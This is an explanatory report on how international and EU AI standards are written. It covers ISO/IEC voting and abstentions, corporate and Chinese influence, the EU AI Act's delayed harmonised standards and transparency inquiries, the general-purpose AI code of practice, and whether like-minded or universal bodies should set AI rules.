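Whoever proposes a standard usually supplies a draft or an outline, which gives them a head start. Suppose a company proposes testing hiring software by comparing the acceptance rates of men and women. A delegate who prefers to compare rejection rates must persuade the group to change the text. If the group had started with a blank page, the company would have had to argue for its choice too. The other experts may also accept a reasonable draft because writing a new one would take months.

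A first draft can have wide influence, as an example from retail shows. In 2004, GS1, the organisation behind product barcodes, submitted a specification for radio tags that identify goods. It became the basis of an international standard, and companies now sell more than 20 billion compliant tags a year, according to JTC 1. This seems to have worked well, since shops and suppliers all benefit from tags that any reader can scan. A specification for measuring harm could spread just as widely, even if the people harmed had no part in writing it.

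JTC 1 also lets 18 approved organisations submit finished specifications. According to JTC 1, industry consortia like this route because an ISO/IEC standard has more international acceptance and legitimacy than their own specifications. The committee gets a tested document and avoids duplicating work. But most of the discussion has already happened inside the consortium, where a country or a consumer group may not have been represented. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these faster routes involve less rigorous scrutiny, which increases the risk of corporate capture.

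### How abstentions affect a vote

Under the long-standing rule in the ISO/IEC Directives, a draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those of other national bodies, are against. Abstentions do not count as votes.

Suppose a committee with 45 participating members votes on the draft test for hiring software. Nineteen members vote in favour, six vote against and 20 abstain, and no other country votes. The draft passes because 76% of the 25 votes are in favour and 24% are against, although only 42% of the participating members support it.

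One more vote against would have stopped the draft. With 19 votes in favour and seven against, the opponents would have had 27% of the votes, above the limit of a quarter. Any of the 20 countries that abstained could therefore have forced the committee to reconsider by voting against and giving technical reasons. If two observing members had also voted in favour, the opponents' share would have fallen to exactly a quarter and the draft would still have passed.

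Abstaining is often the responsible choice. A national body with one part-time expert may not have studied the draft or asked anyone at home about it, and a guess would not represent its people any better. But when many countries abstain for this reason, the result mainly reflects the opinions of countries that have the resources to form one. The tally also doesn't show whether a country abstained because it had no objection or because it had no staff to review the draft, so outsiders who see that a committee reported 76% support learn very little about what the other 20 members thought.

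### Companies in several countries

Each country has one vote, whether it is India or Ireland. This protects small countries from large ones, but it also lets a company influence several votes by placing experts on several national committees to argue for the same position. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that companies do place experts on more than one committee.

It is normal for a company to take part in standards work in more than one country, and doing so does not prove that it coordinates its experts. INCITS runs the American committee that follows SC 42, and its membership page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. It also lists Nokia of America and Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, which belong to Finnish and Japanese companies. These two subsidiaries have engineers in the United States and a legitimate interest in American positions,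 and their parent companies can also seek a voice at home.

The practice becomes a problem when few other experts are there to challenge the company. In a country with 40 active experts from universities, hospitals and rival firms, one company's employee has to persuade the others, but in a country with three, the employee may write the national position because nobody else has time. Seven votes against would have blocked the draft on hiring software, so a company that opposed it could have concentrated on a few thinly staffed committees instead of the largest ones, which are harder to persuade.

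Such a company might still be right about the draft, and its employees may know more about the subject than anyone else involved. But its objections, coming from seven countries, look like seven independent judgments. A committee that knew who employed the experts behind each national position could weigh the objections properly.

### AI developers that stay away

OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies largely stay out of the standards bodies, partly because they have little incentive to take part. According to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, these companies also have no tradition of standards work and prefer newer groups that produce guidance faster.

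Developers who are absent from a committee cannot weaken its text, but their absence may also leave the committee without knowledge it needs. A committee writing about testing language models may not know how developers train the models, how often they change them or which tests have stopped being useful, and it could end up with a standard that suits an older kind of system. It could get some of this knowledge from university researchers, former employees or MLCommons, one of SC 42's liaison organisations, although none of them knows everything that a company knows about its unreleased models.

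"Industry influence" can be misleading, because the companies with the most delegates may sell chips, cloud services or business software, and their interests can differ from those of AI developers. For example, a cloud company might favour a demanding record-keeping rule because it sells storage.

### What China's 78 standards are

In November 2026, China's market regulator announced that, by its own count, the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* in the state-run *Global Times*. Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular sectors, including manufacturing and smart cities.

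The 78 standards that China "led" include some still in development, because the Chinese expression, 牵头研制, means taking the lead in developing something. The expression appears in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式 AI 治理国际标准提案*, an account of the same press conference on the technology site IT之家. One of the official's examples, the first part of a series on predicting when industrial equipment will need maintenance, had been published. Another, a project on AI for running smart cities, had only just received approval. The regulator also mentioned a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which it called a proposal.

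A country can lead a standards project without controlling it. The smart-city project that China leads involves experts from 16 countries, and the finished text will need votes from other national bodies. Like any proposer, China has the advantage of choosing the subject and usually supplying the first draft.

The figure of 78 is also hard to turn into a share. In September 2025, SC 42 had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, for a total of 101. If all 29 of China's general standards belonged to SC 42, China would have led about 29% of that total, or less if the committee has added projects since. The 49 sectoral standards probably belong mostly to other committees, so dividing 78 by 101 would greatly exaggerate China's role. Ranking China against Germany or the United States would require a count that uses the same definition for all three.

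China's other figures are more modest. According to IT之家, China has nearly 400 registered experts in ISO and IEC's work on AI and 155 registrations in SC 42, covering every working group. An expert who belongs to two groups counts twice in the second figure. SC 42 reported more than 800 individual experts in 2025, so China's share was probably no more than about 19%. That is roughly proportionate to its share of the world's population, about 17%, and China holds only one of the 19 officers' posts. Even so, the committee's 75 countries average about 11 experts each, and most national bodies could not follow every working group.

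The Chinese government has encouraged this work. In 2024, four government departments set a target of taking part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026 (崔, 2024, *我国人工智能产业将新制定50项以上国家标准和行业标准*). The announced total of 78 is far higher, though the two counts may cover different kinds of project. The departments also encouraged companies, universities and research institutes to recognise standards work when they assess and reward their staff. This addresses the shortage of time that limits other countries' participation, because a Chinese engineer who spends a year on a draft may now get credit for it at work.

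ISO/IEC 5259-4 shows what a country can gain by leading work on a standard. Chinese experts led the work on this one, which describes how organisations should manage the quality of the data they use to train AI, including how people label it. SC 42 approved the project plan in October 2020 and published the standard in July 2024. European bodies have since adopted it, and more than 30 European countries use it as a technical reference when they assess compliance, according to IT之家's *中国牵头制定，人工智能训练数据质量国际标准成 30 余个欧洲国家重要技术参考*. The article relays Chinese state television and does not name the European bodies, and a technical reference is weaker than a legal requirement. But if the account is accurate, a labelling company in Poland may now organise its work around a process set out in a Chinese-led standard.

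How much this should concern other countries depends on the subject. Factory owners in Shenzhen and Stuttgart both want to know when a machine will break down, so it matters little which of them drafts a standard for predicting breakdowns. A standard on AI for running cities could affect how closely officials watch residents, and people in different countries disagree about how much surveillance is acceptable. Other countries would have good reason to send experts to that project, just as they would if an American software company were drafting a test for bias in hiring.

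## What happened when the EU rested its AI law on standards?

The EU's AI Act is the fullest test so far of an AI law that leaves its technical detail to standards bodies. The two bodies that took on the work, CEN and CENELEC, missed both their deadlines. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, six days before the first of those duties were due to apply. By early December companies could rely on only one harmonised standard. Much of the drafting took place out of public view, and in November the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission to make it more transparent.

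### From a legal duty to a standard

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves certain purposes in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage the software's risks, train it on suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which the Act does not define.

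EU product law has worked this way since 1985, when legislators began to confine themselves to "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards. In February 2026 the European Commission described the procedure for AI in a reply to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration. The Commission first sends a formal request to one or more European standards bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Drafting then proceeds much as it does at ISO. Expert working groups prepare a draft, anyone may comment on it through a national body during a public enquiry, and it then goes to a formal vote.

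The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements the standard covers. If the Lyon company followed a cited standard on record-keeping, a regulator would presume that its records were adequate but could still question the accuracy of its rankings.

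The Commission assesses standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. These criteria are hard to satisfy together when the law requires "appropriate" accuracy, because the drafter must either interpret the word by setting a figure or leave the choice to the company.

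The European Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it. As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies deliver late or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. A company that follows these rules gets the same presumption.

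The missed deadlines gave the Commission grounds to use this power, but in February 2026 it said it was not planning to. It valued how standards work brings industry and other groups to agreement, and it thought official guidance could fill the gaps for a while. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Staffing may be another reason for caution, since a dozen officials had been enough to review JTC 21's drafts, but writing replacements would probably take many more.

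### Missed deadlines

The Commission sent its request for standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. Euractiv's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek-language report on an earlier draft of the request, lists the subjects as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, cybersecurity and ways of checking compliance. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties was already warning then that standards bodies might be poorly equipped to deal with bias.

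Most of the dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC create JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and sets a new deadline of August 2025 |
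| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the second deadline |
| July 2026 | The amendment postponing the high-risk duties enters into force |
| October 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first harmonised standard for the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Commission's first deadline allowed 23 months for a whole set of standards, in a field where many of the test methods did not yet exist. A single European standard takes six years on average, according to Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, or about three times as long. JTC 21 finished its first harmonised standard 41 months after the request, 18 months late. That was still faster than average, if the Commission's average starts from a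 similar point, so the delay reflects an unrealistic timetable at least as much as slow drafting.

The Commission told the Ombudsman about "challenges being faced within JTC 21" but gave little detail. Its review of all the drafts in February 2025, two months before a deadline, offers some clues. Officials found basic problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. The subject was also new to the drafters, because harmonised standards had mostly dealt with product safety, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights.

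In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, so fewer people would do more of the writing. The two organisations could also publish a draft straight after a successful public enquiry, without the separate formal vote. That vote was the last stage at which national bodies could reject a text that had changed since the enquiry.

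### The postponement

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). It delayed the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

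Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), a legal commentary on the negotiations, gives two reasons. Legislators did not expect the full set of standards until late 2026, and several member states had been slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies that would enforce the Act. The commentary calls this rationale "operational rather than political".

That is only partly right. Companies are allowed to prove compliance without harmonised standards, so legislators could have kept the original dates and accepted higher costs and more legal uncertainty for companies. By postponing the duties, they spared companies those costs but made job applicants, pupils and patients wait longer for protection. Either choice might be defensible, but the delay was going to burden someone, and deciding whom is a political matter.

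For some people the wait could last much longer than 16 months. Systems that enter service before the new dates fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). If the Lyon company's software enters service in October 2027, it could stay outside those rules for years. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from its first day.

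The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if some standards are still missing. But legislators could postpone the duties again, and after one postponement companies may be tempted to wait for another.

### The only standard so far

In October 2026, CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems for providers of high-risk AI. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's early December update, *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires such a system. As of October, European Parliament Research listed the other standards as still under development.

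The Lyon company can therefore use EN 18286 to show that it organises its work properly. It still has no harmonised standard for the two questions that matter most to a rejected applicant, which are how accurate its rankings are and whether its training data is suitable.

JTC 21 may adopt international standards, but the European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17. In its view, the standard addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. This is slightly unfair, since ISO/IEC 42001 also covers effects on individuals, but the objection is still reasonable because the standard lets each organisation set its own risk criteria.

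The decision has consequences outside Europe. A software company in Bengaluru may already follow ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that India's national body can vote on. If it wants to sell hiring software in France, it now has a strong reason to follow EN 18286 as well, but India has no vote in CEN or CENELEC. The company can prove compliance another way, but it would have to build the case itself.

### Who wrote the drafts

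In a January 2025 study, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants in JTC 21 and concluded that more than half worked for companies or consultancies. Universities supplied 16% and civil society 9%.

The group put these figures to the European Commission before publication. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) agreed that industry supplied most participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the study had missed over a quarter of them.

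Those missing experts could change the result. More than half of 143 is at least 72 people. If the committee had exactly 200 members and none of the other 57 worked for a company or consultancy, the corporate share could be as low as 36%. If most of the 57 did, it would still be above half.

A task group within JTC 21 began its own survey in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the survey found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. This finding and the campaign group's study could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict. For example, a self-employed adviser whose main client is a cloud company might count as a consultant in the study and as an independent in the survey. Only participants can access the platform that holds the survey results, so outsiders cannot check how many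 experts replied or how the task group classified them.

A list of the experts' employers would help settle the matter, but the Commission says it has none. The platform records which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. A code of conduct also restricts JTC 21's members from revealing other participants' identities or employers.

The campaign group also asked whether it was a conflict of interest for Microsoft to host a full meeting of JTC 21 at its Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission answered that Ireland's national body had chosen the venue, and that the next meeting was at a university in Bath. Hosting a meeting for free is weak evidence of undue influence, and knowing who pays the experts for the months they spend drafting would be more useful.

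### Help for consumers, workers and small firms

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's main law on standards, requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage and facilitate the participation of all relevant groups, including small firms, consumers, workers and environmental organisations. They must report on this to the Commission every year. For AI, the Commission's request added a report every six months.

The Regulation also lets the EU fund one organisation for each of these four interests. All four organisations follow JTC 21's work, though to different degrees.

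| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins several working groups |

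The grants come to about €4.2 million a year, but they pay for work on every kind of European standard, from toys to lifts. The trade unions' grant would cover only a handful of full-time staff for all this work. The European Commission acknowledges that the four organisations still struggle with how long and costly the process is and with a shortage of expertise.

None of them has a vote, because only national bodies vote, and the Regulation sets no quota for their experts. They can still gain real influence by working on the standards. Small Business Standards leads the group responsible for EN 18286 and for the drafts on risk management and conformity assessment. Other civil society organisations, including the children's rights group 5Rights, also take part, and the Commission says far more experts in law and fundamental rights have joined than is usual for product standards. This counts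 in JTC 21's favour, although product standards are an undemanding comparison for a committee whose work affects fundamental rights.

### Two judgments on standards as law

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it harder to treat this work as a private matter. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from a dispute over stone supplied for a building in Ireland. The Court held that it could interpret the European standard for such stone, even though a private body had written it, because a harmonised standard with legal effects forms part of EU law. It also held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

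In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The Commission refused, partly to protect the copyright of the standards bodies, which earn money from selling copies. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. A trade union should therefore be able to read EN 18286 without buying it. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to put this right of free access into legislation.

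The judgments do not settle the status of drafts, minutes and experts' contributions. The European Commission argues that these are not part of EU law, and so are not covered by the second ruling, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard. This is a reasonable reading of the case. But the main choices about how to measure bias or accuracy are made during drafting, and by the time the Commission cites the standard, the public can read those choices but can do little to change them.

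### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes and working documents of JTC 21. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committee and suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

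Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in the adoption*, she pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She also questioned the Commission's statement, in its reply to the campaign group, that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produced "or the way in which they produce it". She found this hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

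In February 2026 the Commission partly retreated, accepting that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting but insisting that the technical content belonged to the standards bodies. It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act. They attend meetings and explain the law but do not vote or draft.

The Commission refused to apply the rules for its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that such a rule would exclude every company that makes AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but members could still be required to disclose them. An engineer from Microsoft, for example, could state her employer and carry on drafting.

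The other objections vary in strength. In its reply to the campaign group, the Commission cited the protection of personal data, which is a real concern for volunteers who do not want their names online. JTC 21 could address it by publishing only the number of experts from each employer. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This may be true of a nearly finished draft, which someone could use instead of buying the standard. The argument is much less convincing for a list of employers, because nobody would otherwise buy one.

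There is also a case for keeping some meeting discussions confidential. Delegates may find it easier to abandon a bad position if their first remarks are not made public, and a company may share more about a failure of its own product. These benefits would not justify concealing which organisations took part or which amendments the group accepted.

Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She said the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and what it did to include different groups. Transparency remained unresolved. She noted that the Court had never decided whether the public interest in disclosure extended to minutes, agendas and lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting to establish what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

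On 27 November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman oversees EU institutions and has no authority over private bodies, so her request concerns what the Commission should ensure the standards bodies do. Her requests are not legally binding. The Commission has some leverage over the standards bodies because it issues the requests for standards, helps to fund the system and decides which standards to cite. Its October proposal to revise the standards rules also includes new transparency and accountability requirements, but Parliament and the member states have yet to approve it.

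### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for them, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission directed developers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, among them Yoshua Bengio. About 1,000 participants registered to contribute, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations. They could comment on three successive drafts, which the Commission published. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. The process began at the end of September 2024 and produced a final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

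JTC 21 took more than four times as long to produce its first harmonised standard as the code's 13 experts took to produce the code. This was partly because the experts could settle disagreements themselves after reading the comments, while JTC 21 had to build consensus among national delegations. The public could follow the code more easily because each draft appeared online, but a country that disliked the text could not vote against it. The body that the experts worked for had also chosen them, so a great deal depended on whom it chose.

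The consultancies that the Commission hired to help with the process also drew criticism. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaign groups including Corporate Europe Observatory planned to complain to the Ombudsman about the consultancies' conflicts of interest. Even when a draft is published, readers still need to know who influenced it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI's signature suggests that a developer may accept detailed commitments even if it largely stays out of the formal standards bodies, at least when a regulator backs the text and the process is short.

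The code gives its signatories less legal protection than a harmonised standard would. The Commission presents it as a comparable tool for showing compliance, but only a standard cited in the Official Journal creates the presumption of conformity. Meta, which did not sign the code, still has to meet the Act's requirements and must show in some other way that it does.

The Commission could strengthen the code by adopting it through an implementing act, a type of EU legislation that would give it "general validity" across the Union. A complainant suggested this to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in February 2026 that covered the Commission's reasons for adopting or not adopting such an act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The inquiry also covered energy-use reporting, and in October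 the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the close of an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption. An implementing act would give the work of 13 appointed experts a legal status that company signatures alone cannot, and Meta would have good reason to ask how the Commission chose those experts.

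## Should AI standards be set by like-minded countries or by all?

India has no vote on EN 18286, a European standard that Indian software companies may have to follow. Other groups of like-minded countries write AI rules that outsiders end up using, while ISO, IEC and the ITU are open to every country. A small group can usually agree sooner, but a universal body has a better claim to set rules for everyone. The most promising arrangement is for a few countries to write a first draft that a universal body can change before adopting it.

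### The case for a small group

Governments that already agree on most things can settle the rest quickly. The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) began its Hiroshima process on advanced AI in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers that October. JTC 21 took 41 months to produce its first harmonised standard, though a voluntary code is much easier to write than a standard. The G7 code gave developers an agreed text to work from while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. It remains in use, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing that includes notes from an expert meeting, mentions a recent update to the Hiroshima process's reporting framework.

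Countries that share values can also write a stronger standard. Suppose a committee is writing a standard for how chatbot companies keep records of customers' conversations. Canada and Germany might argue about whether to delete the records after 30 days or 90, but both would expect the police to need legal authority to read them. A government that reads private messages as it pleases would oppose this safeguard, and a committee that needs consensus might then leave the subject out. A group without that government could keep the safeguard.

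Some work also depends on trust. When government institutes that test advanced AI models compare results, they may have to reveal how they made a model give dangerous answers, and the risk of a leak grows with each institute that joins. The network of these AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Kenya and Singapore, so a small group does not have to be Western.

*UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, said smaller groups of governments need not wait for all 193 member states to agree on a common framework. She pointed to coalitions from several regions that had advanced action on climate change and human rights.

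A like-minded group may leave out China, whose participation matters a great deal. Chinese companies build some of the most capable models and let anyone download many of them. If only democracies agree on a test for dangerous capabilities, a criminal can still use a model that hasn't been tested.

### The case for a body open to all

A universal body can give a say to people who would be affected by a small group's rules. A job applicant in Cebu has no representative in the G7, but the Philippines can join an ISO committee and vote on a hiring standard. Many national standards bodies do little for people in her position, and hers may be no better, but she can at least take a complaint to it.

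Some rules also fail unless nearly every country adopts them. Suppose 40 countries require AI agents to identify themselves as AI when they contact a bank. A fraudster can run his agent from a country without that rule, and a bank in Ghana will have trouble telling it from a human customer. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, argues on similar grounds that AI governance must be global to be effective. It adds that broad agreement helps prevent countries from competing to offer the weakest rules.

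Trade law gives universal bodies a further advantage. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna was not a relevant international standard, because it came from an agreement that countries could join only by invitation, and so the body behind it was not open to every WTO member. An AI standard from an invitation-only group could fail for the same reason, and other governments would then have no duty under Article 2.4 to base their regulations on it.

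International standards bodies have a large potential reach. ISO has 170 national members, the IEC has nearly as many member countries, and the ITU has 194 member states, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). But membership does not guarantee use. The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described the adoption of international AI standards as low, so the wider adoption these bodies could bring has mostly yet to happen.

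### Countries outside the main initiatives

The UN advisory body found that 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

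| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 0 of 29 | 0% |
| Eastern European | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| African | 48 of 54 | 89% |

The report also notes that only the G7 members had joined all seven initiatives, but one of these was a G7 statement, so no other country could have joined them all. The figure of 118 is more informative but also limited. The count excluded UN agreements, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and most regional work, so some of the 118 countries may have been active elsewhere. It also treated countries that signed a finished declaration the same as those that wrote it. A fuller count would probably show an even wider gap in influence.

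### Liberal-democratic values in the OECD framework

The OECD's framework draws on both approaches. It starts from "values shared by liberal democracies", yet it also calls for inclusive forums and international norms "based on shared values". It does not explain who must share the values behind an international norm. If only liberal democracies must share them, other countries can only accept or refuse the norms they are offered, but if everyone in the forum must, negotiation may remove some of the values the OECD started with.

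The OECD's wording is easy to defend as advice to its own members. Every government brings its values to a negotiation, and stating them is more honest than presenting them as neutral engineering. Governments can also move from a starting point as they negotiate.

A universal standards body cannot use the same starting point, because many of its members are not liberal democracies. It could instead rely on commitments those members have already made. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy. A delegate who wants a safeguard for chatbot records can appeal to the declaration without asking Vietnam to adopt Canada's political system. The UN advisory body takes this approach by basing AI governance on the UN Charter and international human rights law.

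Countries still disagreed at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars.

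But the division did not match OECD membership. Japan and Türkiye, both OECD members, also did not mention human rights in their statements, while Uruguay is not a member. An omission from a short speech is weak evidence of what a government believes, and Japan has endorsed the OECD's principles, which include human rights. Even so, a committee would learn more by asking each delegation about a specific clause than by inferring its position from its membership of a group.

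### Can a few countries write principles for all?

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition has spread to the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations, which shows that a small group of countries can write a text that others use.

This is good evidence for definitions but much weaker evidence for values. Governments benefit from using the same words, and the definition does not require anyone to uphold a value such as treating job applicants fairly. The list of users also makes the definition seem more widely accepted outside the OECD than it is. The United States and most EU countries are OECD members, so they were adopting a text they had helped to write. The UN's use of the definition is better evidence of its appeal to countries outside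 the OECD.

The G20 is more politically varied than the OECD, with members including China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its AI principles, the G20 adopted principles drawn from them, with the same language on human-centred values and fairness. So countries with very different governments can accept principles that like-minded countries wrote, at least when the principles are general enough for each to interpret in its own way.

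Countries that agree on a principle disagree again when somebody has to turn it into a test. The UN advisory body found that the number of AI standards from ISO/IEC, the ITU and the IEEE had risen from three in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, yet "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" still had no agreed definitions. China and Canada can both endorse fairness but disagree about whether a test of fairness in hiring should compare ethnic groups. A small group of countries can reasonably offer others a finished definition, but if it offers them a finished test of fairness, they have good reason to ask for the power to change it.

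### From Seoul to New Delhi

The universal route has recently produced many meetings and a few promises. ISO, the IEC and the ITU issued the Seoul Statement at an AI standards summit on 2 December 2025. Its full text appears in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), and it makes four commitments:

- to include "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, meaning how an AI system interacts with people, organisations and society;
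- to deepen the understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other;
- to strengthen an inclusive community of governments, companies and other groups that develops and applies standards;
- to improve co-operation between the public and private sectors on training and other capacity building.

The first commitment is a real change for organisations whose technical report treated bias as a kind of inaccuracy. If a committee took it seriously, a standard for hiring software would have to cover how managers use the software's rankings as well as how accurate those rankings are. The commitment on human rights is weaker, because the three organisations could deepen their understanding without changing any standard. The accompanying text says that standards "should be developed considering human rights", but leaves each committee to decide what that involves. The statement includes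 no deadlines, budget or way to measure progress.

Attendance was also modest for a summit on global standards. ISO said on the opening day that it expected more than 300 people from 65 countries, but the ITU later counted about 270 from 49, or about a quarter of the world's countries.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 attracted many more governments. The summit series began at Bletchley Park in 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration. More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Only 75 countries had joined any of the initiatives the UN advisory body counted, so even if all 75 signed in New Delhi, about 15 of the other 118 must have signed too.

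The summit agenda changed as the series grew. Hickok and colleagues say the earlier summits concentrated on the risks of the most advanced models, safety research and AI in the public interest, while the New Delhi summit prioritized sovereignty and access to AI. This complicates the usual trade-off between participation and speed, because new members can also disagree about which problem to solve first. For example, a government whose schools lack reliable internet may care more about affordable computing than about testing models that no company there is building.

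The New Delhi commitments are voluntary, and the declaration has no mechanism for tracking them. Hickok and colleagues also criticise it for not addressing human rights. Civil society groups had sessions on the official programme, but these had little connection to the decisions, and the organisers excluded the groups on the day the Indian prime minister spoke. Hickok and her colleagues organised a side event for such groups, so they have an interest in these groups having a larger role. Their structural criticism is still sound, because the summits have no permanent secretariat. Each host therefore decides whom to admit, and nobody is responsible for checking the previous year's promises.

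### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue by consensus, and EJIL: Talk! calls it the first universal forum on AI governance with a mandate from the Assembly. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended its meeting on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN presented the Dialogue as a correction to rules shaped mostly by countries with advanced AI industries. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports the UN's promise that every government would have an equal seat.

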